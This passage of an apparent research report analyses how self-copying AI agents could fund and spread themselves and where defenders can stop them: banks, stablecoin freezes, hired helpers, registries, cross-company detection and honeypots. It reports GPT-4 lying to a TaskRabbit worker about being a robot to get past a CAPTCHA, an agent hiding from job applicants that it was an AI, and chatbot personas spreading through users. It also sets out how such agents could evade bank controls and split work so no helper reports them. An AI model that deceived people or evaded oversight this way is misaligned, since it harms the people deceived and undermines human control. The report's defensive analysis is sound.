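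None of this shows that automatons earned more than they spent. Registrations measure people's curiosity, and an agent that uses up $1,000 in minutes is spending too quickly. Much of the money around the project came from human speculation. Nancy reports that a cryptocurrency named after Conway was briefly worth more than $11 million in total before its price fell sharply.

The automatons were also far from independent. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected that most such agents still relied on models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. If Conway Cloud closed, or if the model companies stopped serving it, the agents that used it would have to find other suppliers or stop, however much money they had. A whole population of agents therefore shared the level 2 choke point.

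COAI Research's *Position* raises the separate concern that an agent about to run out of money has a strong incentive to interpret its written laws in whatever way lets it keep going. This is a reasonable worry about any agent with this design, although COAI thought the current versions probably couldn't do serious harm.

### Would competition leave any profit?

Lawful companies can run the same models more cheaply than a lone replicator, and competition between them could remove the profit from honest work. If an agent can make $20 a day by writing product descriptions, companies can start thousands of similar agents and cut prices until the work pays little more than it costs. In the earlier example, the replicator would have no surplus left if its income fell from $60 to $40 a day. Companies can also offer refunds and sign contracts, which makes them a safer choice for customers.

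Prices take time to fall, however, and a company has to cover taxes, salaries and legal costs that a replicator may avoid. Qu and colleagues add that an agent only needs to profit from some narrow kind of work for long enough to build up savings. But if competition cuts the surplus to $2 a day, the $400 copy takes 200 days to fund, which gives defenders more than six months to find its parent.

Fraud largely avoids this price competition. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built for honest work could gradually turn to crime if it keeps adjusting its methods to increase revenue. If the agent in the example made a surplus of $80 a day from fraud, it could fund a copy in five days. A bank that took a week to close the agent's account would be too late to prevent the first copy.

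A replicator that commits fraud also competes with human criminals, who can use the same models against the same victims. Victims who paid by card can ask their bank to reverse the payment, and a seller with too many reversals loses its account. Fraud therefore brings a replicator more money, but if it depends on cards, it has less time before it loses its account. The history of email spam shows how much dependence on card payments can matter.

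### Three banks behind 95% of the goods

The businesses that sold pills, imitation watches and counterfeit software through spam email had much in common with a replicator. They used hacked computers, disposable web addresses and hosts in many countries, and replaced whatever they lost. In their 2011 paper *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of these businesses that was hardest to replace.

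Researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010, visited the sites and grouped them by the business that ran them. They bought goods from these businesses and worked with the bank that had issued their payment cards to learn where the money went. In a card payment, the customer's bank sends the money through a network such as Visa to the seller's bank, called the acquiring bank. The researchers could identify the acquiring bank for 76 purchases, which went through only 13 banks. When they weighted the businesses by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods.

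Other parts of the business were concentrated too, and a single company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web addresses. But a seller could buy another address for less than a dollar and move to another host almost at once. Getting a new bank took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept such a risky customer.

Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for another four months. Some sellers changed banks, nearly always to one already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. The researchers proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. This blacklist could be updated with a few test purchases, faster than a seller could open a new account. American banks had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

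### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Companies whose products the spammers were counterfeiting soon tried a version of this. Krebs on Security (2012) explains the procedure. Somebody complains to Visa or MasterCard, which warns the seller's bank that it may be fined. The bank investigates, then must either dispute the complaint, prevent further sales of that kind, or pay fines that increase over time. Visa had also tightened its rules in June 2011, requiring banks that took on new high-risk online sellers to have at least $100 million in capital.

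*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured how complaints affect the accounts that sellers use to take payments. Over two years, the researchers tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy businesses and 15 sellers of counterfeit software. Of these, 429 went through, using 30 banks. The researchers also obtained records of which accounts had drawn complaints, and all but a handful of those accounts disappeared within 30 days.

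The researchers then looked at what happened to the next purchases from a business after one of its accounts had gone out of use:

| Next purchases | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from one bank to another, but the table doesn't show that they drove many out of business, because purchases started failing about as often without a complaint. After complaints, purchases failed for 6 of 16 software accounts but only 4 of 32 pharmacy accounts.

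These numbers are small, and the stronger evidence for the software trade comes from the sellers. In November 2011, one business told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade, and a week later that all such programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this collapse to the persistence of a large software company, which had complained about every seller and then pursued each new account, so a bank that took on one of these customers could expect trouble at once.

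Even a successful move was expensive. Banks typically held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days in case customers demanded refunds. A seller that lost its account could also lose this money, which was often more than $1 million.

The surviving sellers adapted, which made the choke point harder to use but did not eliminate it. Some stopped selling the products of whichever company was complaining, and others misdescribed their business to the bank. Many tried to recognise investigators' test purchases and refuse them. This also drove away real customers. After one pharmacy business began asking for photo identification, one of its advertisers said that only about 10% of orders were going through. The practice lasted nonetheless, and McCoy (2016) described payment companies that shared lists of suspected test buyers.

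A replicator that sold to the public by card would be in much the same position as the spammers. Defenders could buy something from it, learn which bank received the money and ask that bank to act. However, they might lack the motive they had against spam. Drug and software companies had a reason to pay for test purchases month after month because they were losing sales to counterfeiters, but nobody has the same reason to pursue an agent that does honest translations.

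### The case for governing agents through finance

In September 2025, Bank Underground, a blog for Bank of England staff, published a proposal to use payments more generally to control AI. Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* argues that payments are easy to measure and block, and that most pass through a few institutions. Banks, card networks and exchanges already have legal duties to identify customers and stop illegal transfers. Although enforcement is imperfect, those duties work because they make forbidden activity harder. The article gives Denton's views and isn't Bank policy.

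Denton suggests treating money that agents control differently from money that people control, and lists five possible measures:

- owners would have to register wallets that an agent controls
- payment companies would manage more strictly how software connects to their systems
- agents could spend only up to a limit, or only on certain things
- unusual payments by agents would trigger a review
- authorities would have powers ready to cut agents off in dangerous situations

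One advantage of this approach is that a regulator can reverse it by raising the limits if agents turn out to be less dangerous than feared. By contrast, nobody can recall a model's weights after their release.

This seems a sensible plan for agents with a known owner. A spending limit would have helped the journalist in one of Denton's examples, whose AI assistant spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking. The plan is much less certain to work on a replicator, because registration and spending limits apply only to wallets that somebody has identified as an agent's. A replicator that used a person's bank account would look like that person. The worms that run on stolen machines are a clear exception to Denton's claim that, at least in today's economy, AI systems can't act at a meaningful scale without access to finance.

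### Wallets and payments without a bank

The main objection to relying on finance as a choke point is that an agent can avoid banks by using cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a wallet on the blockchain. Marino and Juels add that nobody can normally halt or reverse payments from it either, since a government would have to control most of the computers that maintain the blockchain.

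Payments between programs are also getting easier. x402, an open standard, lets a website charge for each request. When an agent asks for something, the website replies with a price and an address to pay. The agent sends the money, usually in a stablecoin, repeats the request and gets its answer. The agent needs no account or card, and each payment can be as small as a cent.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google and a group of payment companies, supports both cards and stablecoins. Unlike x402, which removes a check on the customer, AP2 adds one by using signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. This makes it less useful to a replicator with no user behind it, unless the replicator has a willing or deceived person to sign.

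Denton replies that most suppliers and employers still use ordinary money, so an agent paid in cryptocurrency would have to convert it through an exchange, which can check identity. Marino and Juels agree that exchanges are a point of control, but they note that some enforce the rules poorly or operate where there are none. More importantly, an agent doesn't have to convert anything if its suppliers accept cryptocurrency.

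Some suppliers of what a replicator needs already accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and a growing number of cloud services. Conway Cloud sells both machines and models this way. An agent could therefore earn, save and spend without using a bank. This makes Denton's reply weaker for replicators than for most businesses, because a replicator needs very little besides computing power, while a restaurant has to pay rent and buy vegetables, which it can't do in stablecoins.

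Earning money is still harder than spending it. McCoy and colleagues report that some counterfeit software sellers tried Bitcoin after losing their banks, but it failed, apparently because customers wanted to pay by card. Cryptocurrency is much easier to use now than it was in 2012, but a translation agency or a small shop that hires a freelancer will usually still expect to pay through a bank or a marketplace. An agent that accepts only cryptocurrency has fewer customers, and perhaps very few, judging by the tiny revenues on the build or die platform. Fraud and theft don't have this problem if victims already own cryptocurrency or can be persuaded to pay in it.

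### What a stablecoin issuer can freeze

Stablecoins bring back part of the control that cryptocurrency was meant to remove. A company issues the coins and promises to exchange them for dollars. The coins exist as entries in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, and the issuer can include a blocklist in that program. If the issuer adds an address to the list, the coins held there can't be moved. Marino and Juels note that the issuers of both major stablecoins, USDC and Tether, can freeze funds selectively.

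After a freeze, the agent still has its keys and can spend other currencies, such as Bitcoin, from the same wallet. It can also create a new address in moments and receive payments there. But it can't move the frozen coins, and it can't recover them by copying itself, because a child with the same keys is blocked too. In the earlier example, the agent loses $300 and more than two weeks if the freeze comes on day 15.

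The payment systems that suit agents best rely heavily on stablecoins. The services on build or die use x402 and receive USDC, so the company that issues USDC could freeze everything they earn. An agent could instead keep its savings in a cryptocurrency without an issuer, but the price may fall by a tenth in a week while the agent's server bill stays the same. The agent would also have to pay a fee for each conversion.

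To freeze an agent's money, a stablecoin issuer has to know which address to freeze and act before the money moves. Payments on most blockchains are public, so investigators can see how much each address receives and where the money goes. They can't tell from these records who owns an address or whether a person or a program controls it. Marino and Juels suggest that issuers ask for proof of human approval, such as a face scan in a phone app, before they allow unusual payments. That would stop an agent acting alone, though perhaps not one with a human helper, and it would inconvenience the many lawful businesses that use automatic payments.

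### How payment rails do on the five tests

| Test | Banks and cards | Stablecoins | Cryptocurrencies without an issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it essential? | Only if customers or suppliers accept nothing else | No. Other coins or a bank could do the job | No |
| Are suppliers few? | Yes for card networks. There are thousands of banks, but few accept risky sellers | Yes. Two issuers are especially important | No company is in control |
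| Is use visible? | Partly. The bank has a name, which may be somebody else's | Payments are public, but owners are not | Usually the same |
| Is replacement slow? | Often. A new seller's account can take days or weeks | No for a new address, but frozen savings are lost | Not applicable, because nobody can close it |
| Is closure cheap for others? | Yes for one account, no for a whole bank | Yes for one address, if the issuer has the right one | No. A ban would affect every lawful user |

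Banks and cards come closest to a durable choke point when a replicator sells to the public, as spammers did. They fail the first test when the replicator can earn and spend cryptocurrency, and they are irrelevant when it steals everything it needs. Unusually, payment controls can work without stopping every payment, because fees, delays and occasional freezes all reduce the surplus from which a replicator pays for its copies. The evidence so far suggests that most agents have no surplus.

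A replicator that is paid entirely in cryptocurrency still has to pay someone who owns a computer to run on it. A cloud company that accepts cryptocurrency cannot rely on a bank to have checked the customer, but it can ask anyone who rents its largest machines for proof of identity.

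## People who help: hired workers, account holders and willing operators

A replicator can't honestly pass an identity check because it has no passport or legal existence, but it can use a person who has both. People can also carry parcels, plug in machines and sign leases. Some people run replicators because they want to.

Helpers differ in what they supply, how much they know about what they are helping, and whether they gain from it (mutualists) or lose (victims).

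| What the helper supplies | Example | What the helper usually knows | Victim or mutualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task | A worker hired online to solve a puzzle or hold a sign | Only the task | Mutualist if paid, victim if not |
| A legal identity | Somebody whose name is on an account | Nothing if the name is stolen, a good deal if it is lent | Victim if stolen; if lent, a mutualist until debts or police arrive |
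| A bank account | A money mule | Often suspects something | Starts as a mutualist and often ends as a victim |
| Physical access | Somebody who keeps other people's computers at home | That somebody is being deceived, but perhaps not by whom | Mutualist until caught |
| Continued operation | The owner of a self-funding agent, or a user who passes on its prompts | That it is an AI | Usually a willing partner, sometimes a harmed one |

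Helpers who know what they are involved in don't always gain more than those who don't. A worker who doesn't know that an AI hired him still gains if he is paid, while a money mule who knows the money is stolen may end up owing all of it to a bank. Whether helpers know matters more to defenders than whether they gain, because people can't refuse or report something they don't know about.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

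In the best-known case, from early 2023, researchers tested an early version of GPT-4. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to tell people from programs, and it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. As Boing Boing (2023) recounts, the worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he helped.

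The model was less independent than the well-known story suggests. It could only write text, so a researcher carried out its browser commands. The record published by the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, shows that a researcher also edited the model's plan. When the model tried to log in to a CAPTCHA-solving service, it met another CAPTCHA and planned to delegate it to another instance of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher replaced that step with a sentence saying that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model continued from there.

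However, the model itself produced the lie, which is the more important part of the result for this subject. The worker suspected the truth and asked directly, but a short excuse satisfied him.

### Who hires people on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a marketplace meant for agents to hire people, opened in February 2026. It lets an agent search for workers, post a task and pay through software. Its website advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but far fewer people have found work there.

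In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 listings visible on 20 February. The listings offered places for 12,049 workers, and requesters had filled between 0.8% and 2.4% of them, depending on which of the study's totals is used. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. About a third of the listings came through software connections instead of the website. Agents may have posted more than that, since an agent can also operate a browser, or fewer, since a person can post through software.

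By the end of May, agents still seemed to be a small minority of requesters. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 listings that asked for actual work. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of them. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and these came from 20 display names. Nobody can check the labels from public data, and in February every listing that arrived through software had carried the label "human". Two rival marketplaces had one listing between them.

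The founder of RentAHuman told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. One completed job paid $70 for two hours in a Budapest square holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but an artist had posted it to try out the site. Another paid €9 for ten minutes of walking in circles outside Porto's city hall, and nobody has explained why. A WIRED reporter offered his services for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

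There is little evidence so far that agents hire people on their own initiative, but plenty that people would accept such work. The typical February listing had 29 applicants. A replicator that advertised a simple job at a fair price would probably find somebody within a day.

Some of the listings sought the kind of help a replicator would need. Mehta and Deshkumar counted eight that sought people to open accounts with other companies and four that sought someone to pose as another person at work. Nearly a third of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample asked workers for some proof of identity, so another such request would not look strange. Seven simple screening rules caught 51 abusive listings from February and flagged only one harmless listing. But Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after reading those listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially if posters learned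 to change their wording.

### An AI manager with a human employer

In the clearest case of an agent hiring people, Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and the task of opening a profitable shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two full-time workers. SFist (2026) reports that Luna failed to tell applicants at their interviews that their only boss would be an AI, and failed to schedule anybody for the opening day.

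People handled everything that required a legal person. They signed the lease and helped with permits, and Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs is the workers' formal employer. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna recommended dismissing a worker after months of warnings and extra training, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna could find and manage workers, though clumsily. A replicator without a company's backing could hire somebody for an afternoon, but it would need a person's or a firm's name to rent a shop or run a payroll.

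### Money mules

Criminals have recruited helpers of this kind for decades. A money mule receives stolen money in their own bank account and sends it on, usually keeping a share. Some mules know they are moving stolen money, while others believe they have found a job processing payments from home.

Every year the European police agency Europol coordinates an operation in which banks and police forces look for mules:

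| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

These numbers show that thousands of new mules were available each year after the previous year's arrests. They don't show whether the total rose or fell, because they depend on how hard the police looked. There were about 37 mules for every recruiter, so removing a recruiter should do more damage than removing a mule, but an agent could do the recruiting itself.

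Banks usually find a mule by following the money after a victim complains, so an account used for theft may last only days. The bank can often reverse the transfer into the mule's account, but not the payment the mule has already sent abroad, so the mule owes the difference. Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that a shortage of mules, rather than of stolen passwords, limited how much thieves could take from bank accounts. If so, mules were the scarcest requirement in Liebig's sense, and having twice as many passwords would not have let a thief steal more.

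Defenders didn't make much use of this. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, then at Cambridge, reported in 2008 that websites recruiting mules stayed online for an average of about 13 days, while ordinary sites that imitated a bank lasted about two. Each bank had a strong reason to remove sites that used its name, but mule recruitment hurt all banks a little, so none took responsibility for it. Replicators could benefit from the same lack of responsibility, since the people they recruit may harm somebody else's customers.

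### Laptop farms

North Korean IT workers have held remote jobs at US companies with the help of Americans. The worker applies under an American's name, and the company mails a laptop to an American address. A helper there keeps it on and connected so the worker can operate it from abroad while appearing to be in the United States. A home with many of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona from October 2020 to October 2023. Prosecutors said it helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies, using 68 stolen identities, and brought in more than $17 million. The FBI found more than 90 laptops in her house, with notes showing the company and identity linked to each. In 2025 a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850. If that is close to what she earned, the scheme paid her about 1% of its revenue.

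Single workers can be much easier to catch than the laptop farm behind them. In July 2024 the security company KnowBe4 noticed malicious software on a new employee's laptop the evening he started using it, and cut the laptop off within about half an hour. But an employer that dismisses one worker learns about only one laptop. Investigators have to connect cases from several employers, for instance through a shared delivery address, to find the farm.

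In June 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had searched 29 known or suspected farms in 16 states. The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 cases of North Koreans getting jobs through the scheme in the year to mid-2025, more than three times as many as in the year before. Court records don't show how long workers take to find a new host, but some already had a second one. According to prosecutors, one customer of a Ukrainian man who ran other American farms asked him to send a laptop to Chapman's farm.

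A replicator could use such a host to keep a computer running in an ordinary home or to receive equipment. If the farms are a guide, the host would keep helping for a long time, but a population that depended on a few hosts would lose dozens of copies in a single search. The North Korean workers also had the support of a government and experienced recruiters, which an agent would not have.

### People who launch agents on purpose

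The owners of Automaton's self-funding agents started them knowingly, some out of curiosity and others in the hope of profit. An owner who receives part of each copy's surplus has a reason to help the population grow and restart it after a takedown.

Such people change what it means to bring R below 1. Suppose each running copy starts 0.16 others a day and defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.2 a day, so R is 0.8. The population would normally die out. But if people launch m new agents a day, its size settles where launches and new copies together balance removals:

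m + 0.16·N = 0.2·N, so N = m / (0.2 − 0.16)

As long as people make ten launches a day, 250 copies remain. If defenders halved R to 0.4, about 83 would remain. Halving the number of launches instead would leave 125. To eliminate the population, defenders also have to stop people from launching more copies.

### Users who copied personas between chatbots

In 2025 some chatbot users began to spread text that produced a particular kind of AI character. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes these "spiral personas", named for their obsessive writing about spirals and recursion. They typically claimed to be conscious and encouraged their users to post on their behalf. Users shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in somebody else's chatbot, and "spores", longer descriptions that let one particular character continue in a new conversation or on another company's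 model. These personas are user-carried replicators, meaning that a person does all the copying.

Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a surge from the beginning of April and a decline in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. OpenAI brought the model back within days, after users campaigned for it. The vast majority of cases had started with GPT-4o, but most large models could continue a persona once it existed. Lopez also tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right type.

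The evidence is good enough to show that people did this, but much weaker on how common it was and why. Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand, but did not report how many fitted the pattern or compare them with a random sample of users. GPT-4o was also the most widely used model at the time, so it would have appeared in many cases even if it had no special tendency to produce such characters. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes the same search in nearly the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation.

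The word "parasitic" is also open to dispute. The most prominent reply to the essay pointed out that people who believe a conscious being is in trouble would naturally want to help it, so they may be acting out of misguided altruism. The commenter compared the essay to a description of Christianity that calls it an odd kind of text that infects its readers and never mentions what Christians believe. Another commenter answered that spreading can be studied without asking whether the claims are true. Both points seem right, but defenders need to know what users believe, because someone who thinks they are rescuing a friend won't respond to a warning about scams. In Lopez's account, users most often recovered after the persona told them a lie that was too obvious.

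*Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites would predict. In standard parasitology, a parasite that spreads only while its host is active does badly if it disables the host. By that logic, the most widespread personas should be fairly mild, and most of the cases Lopez found did not involve psychosis. However, a search of public posts would find mostly active users whether or not the idea were true. A better test would follow individual seeds and count how many new users each one gained per existing user. This would give R, which nobody has yet measured.

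### Plentiful, but identifiable

Pessimists about this choke point can cite the hundreds of thousands of profiles on RentAHuman, the new money mules recruited each year, and a TaskRabbit worker who accepted a poor excuse. A replicator can also divide a job among workers so that each is easy to replace and none sees enough to become suspicious or report anything useful.

Every helper is a person with a name and address, who may fear prison or want a reward. The US government offered up to $5 million for information about Chapman's associates. Fear only partly deters helpers, though. Chapman once told the associates to find somebody else to complete certain federal employment forms, because falsifying them could put her in prison, but she kept the laptops in her house.

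If each copy needs its own helper, every additional copy makes a report more likely, which helps defenders. If every helper independently has a 1% chance of reporting what they see, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 37% with 100 helpers and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. A large population therefore almost certainly can't stay hidden, even among people who don't ask questions. But one report may expose only a single copy, unless the helper serves many of them and keeps notes as Chapman did.

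Defenders should therefore concentrate on roles that require trust or a legal identity. A replicator can find a replacement within an afternoon for somebody who photographs a building, but it relies on a mule not to keep the money and on an account holder not to close the account. Marketplaces could also tell workers when the requester is an agent, as Mehta and Deshkumar recommend. RentAHuman's system records whether a listing came through software. An agent could still hire a person to post its listings, but that person would be another potential witness.

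### Making a named person answer for the copies

Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an agent on RentAHuman usually works for a company or developer who connected it. Courts can often already hold that party responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Holding someone responsible is harder when an agent copies itself, because the person who launched the first agent may not know that later copies exist.

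Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose to settle responsibility before any copying starts. Their system would work as follows:

1. A register lists each agent before it runs and names the person or company responsible for it.
2. That person decides in advance whether the agent may copy itself, how many copies and generations it may create, where they may run and how much they may spend.
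3. Each copy gets its own entry under its parent's, with no more authority than the parent had.
4. Banks, airlines and other businesses refuse to deal with an agent that can't show a valid entry.
5. When the responsible person or another authorised party withdraws an agent's authority, every registered copy below it loses its authority too.

The rules could also make the responsible person liable for copies that an agent creates without registering them. That person would then have a reason to prevent unplanned copying, which is much easier before launch than afterwards.

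The register would be most useful against populations that begin with a careless but honest owner. Blycha and colleagues have yet to test how well it works, and they acknowledge that it can't prevent somebody from copying an open-weight model onto unregistered hardware, or an agent from breaking into a device. It can only reduce what those copies obtain from businesses that check the register, so its value depends on how many businesses join. The register would also create demand for a new kind of helper, people who lend their names to it as some now do to shell companies.

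Other proposals would back liability with money set aside in advance. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has suggested three levels of registration, the highest of which requires a bond, a deposit that could pay for harm. In the earlier example, an agent that saved $20 a day could fund a $400 copy in 20 days. If each copy also needed a $1,000 bond, it would take 70 days, though this would not slow a replicator that never registered. A bond also addresses the risk that an owner with a few hundred dollars could launch copies that do millions of dollars' worth of damage and be unable to pay for it.

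It is still unsettled whether owners should face strict liability, meaning liability even when they were not at fault. Blycha and colleagues worry that this would discourage useful agents if owners had no practical way to limit or insure their risk. That concern is reasonable for an agent that books flights, but the case for strict liability is stronger when somebody deliberately launches an agent that can fund and copy itself, because nobody else can limit it at the start.

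### How helpers do on the five tests

| Test | Hired tasks | Lent names and bank accounts | Willing operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need essential? | Rarely. Most copying needs no physical work | Only where suppliers or customers insist on a checked identity or a bank | Yes for user-carried replicators. Others need a person only to start the first copy, if at all |
| Are suppliers few? | No | No, though each may serve many copies | Unknown, but thousands have tried self-funding agents |
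| Is use visible? | The marketplace can see software connections; workers often can't | Partly. Banks see the payments, and deliveries may share an address | Often. Many operators talk about their agents in public |
| Is replacement slow? | No. It may take hours | Probably slower, because the role needs trust, but nobody has measured it | An agent may be unable to recruit them, but enthusiasm can spread quickly |
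| Is closure cheap for others? | No, if it means closing a marketplace; yes for one listing | Yes for one account. Stricter checks burden everyone | Yes for deliberate replicators. Broad rules would burden hobbyists |

User-carried replicators are the only kind that always fails without people, but punishing the people who help them would make little sense, because pasting a strange text into a chatbot is not a crime. The company that runs the chatbot can act sooner and with less harm, as the decline after GPT-4o's withdrawal suggests. For the other kinds, the most promising target is the names and bank accounts that people lend them, but only while cloud companies and banks keep asking for them. A replicator that can pay a careless host in cryptocurrency, or steal its machines, may never need human help.

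## Detecting copies through what they depend on

A dependency that defenders can't cut off may still reveal a replicator. Whenever a copy rents a machine, calls a model, makes a payment or hires somebody, another party gets a record of it. The copy can delete its own files, but it normally has no access to a card network's payment history or a cloud company's bills.

No single party holds all of these records:

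| Who holds the evidence | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Sign-up details, type of machine, hours of use, amount of traffic | What the program does, and how the customer earns its money |
| Model provider | Prompts, standing instructions and the tools a copy calls | Who pays for the copy's machine; nothing at all if the copy runs its own open-weight model |
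| Payment company | Who paid whom, when and how much | What the customer did with the service it bought |
| Network operator | Which addresses exchange data, including large transfers of weights | The contents, because most traffic is encrypted |
| Individual | One odd job offer, scam message or misbehaving device | Whether the same thing is happening to other people |

Suppose an agent starts ten copies in a month, each with a different cloud company. Each company sees one new customer who pays on time. But if all ten copies use the same model provider, that provider sees ten accounts with almost the same instructions. If the original agent pays for all the machines, its payment company sees one customer paying ten cloud companies. A company whose service the copies share is therefore the most likely to notice the group. If they share no service, somebody has to compare records from several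 companies to find them.

A host that finds a copy could send other companies the copy's network address, its wallet address and the access keys it used. They could then search their own records for matches without exchanging whole customer files.

### How one copy becomes 16

If the number of copies doubles every three days and nobody notices for 12 days, the population doubles four times, so one copy becomes 16. In general,

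copies at detection = 2^(detection delay / doubling time)

Cutting the delay from 12 days to six would leave four copies to find. If the population doubled every day, the 12-day delay would leave 4,096.

A delay of 12 days is realistic, since Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. Finding one of the 16 copies doesn't reveal where the other 15 are. If the company that finds it takes three more days to decide what to do, there will be 32 copies.

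### What counts as a symptom

Epidemiologists face a similar problem with diseases that spread before anybody feels ill. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) modelled two simple measures, isolating people with symptoms and tracing and quarantining the people they have infected. They found that success depends as much on the amount of transmission without symptoms as on R₀, the replication number at the start of an outbreak.

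Let θ be the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any. If isolation prevents a share ε of the remaining transmission, then

R with isolation = R₀ × (θ + (1 − ε)·(1 − θ))

Perfect isolation (ε = 1) reduces this to R₀·θ, the number of people each patient infects before showing symptoms. Isolation alone can therefore stop an outbreak only if that number is below 1.

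| Disease | R₀ | Transmission without symptoms (θ) | R under perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Hong Kong | 2 to 4 | Below 11% | Below 0.5 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | At most 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30 to 50% | Up to about 10 |

SARS patients seem to be most infectious several days after they fall ill, which leaves time to isolate them. Any delay between symptoms and isolation has the same effect as a higher θ, because the patient keeps infecting people.

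For a replicator, a symptom is anything someone can notice and act on. The clearest symptoms are harmful ones, such as a fraud complaint or a hacked server. But a copy that does honest work and pays its rent may never cause a complaint, so θ could be close to 100%. In the report's running example, each copy starts 0.4 others a day, so it replaces itself in two and a half days. If the first symptom usually appears later than that, removing every copy as soon as it shows a symptom won't bring R below 1.

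Monitoring what a copy depends on can reveal it earlier, since it has to open an account or make a payment before it can do any harm. But early symptoms are less specific. Fraser and colleagues note that θ for smallpox depends on whether doctors isolate patients when they develop a fever or wait for the rash. Fever comes sooner, but many other illnesses cause it. Similarly, unusual sign-up details on a new account can appear before any victim complains, but they have many other possible causes.

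Fraser and colleagues also recommend measuring θ early in an outbreak by tracing contacts. Investigators could do the same with the first copies they find, by counting how many others each one started before anybody could have noticed it. The payments and files that a parent sends its copies would help with this count.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose cloud companies open a million new accounts in a month and 100 of them belong to replicators. A test that catches 95% of replicators and wrongly flags only 1% of everybody else would flag 95 replicators and 9,999 innocent customers. Less than 1% of its alarms would be real, even though the test is quite accurate, because innocent customers outnumber replicators by almost 10,000 to one.

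A second test, applied to the flagged accounts, changes this result dramatically if it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's. The last column shows what happens if a fifth of the innocent customers who fail the first test also fail the second:

| | One test | Two independent tests | Two overlapping tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicators flagged | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 9,999 | 100 | 2,000 |
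| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 47% | 4% |
| Review time at 10 minutes per alarm | 42 working weeks | 4 working days | 9 working weeks |

Two tests are likely to flag the same customers when both respond to the same habit. A customer who values privacy might hide their network address and also pay in cryptocurrency, so those two signals together are not much better than one. Signals from different companies are more likely to be independent, which is the best statistical argument for sharing information. For example, a host might notice unusual sign-up details while a model provider notices that the account's instructions match those of a known replicator.

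Requiring both signals also means missing about ten of the 100 replicators. If those ten doubled in number every three days, there would be 100 again in about ten days, so defenders would have to keep repeating the search.

### Decoys that attract AI attackers

A honeypot is a decoy system that looks like a vulnerable machine or service, contains nothing valuable and records what intruders do. It produces few false alarms because honest customers have no reason to use it.

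Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, added hidden instructions to a decoy server. An ordinary attack program ignores such text, but a language model may follow it, which would reveal it. In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, including 8 by potential AI agents, or about one in a million. By December 2025, Palisade Research's website for the project, also called *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, only three of which had also passed a test based on response timing.

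These counts are probably too low, because newer models often recognise and ignore planted instructions. They are also a year old. In December 2026, Amazon described an agent that took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes on one of its decoys, with almost no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*). Within ten seconds, the agent had tried the decoy's fake cloud credentials.

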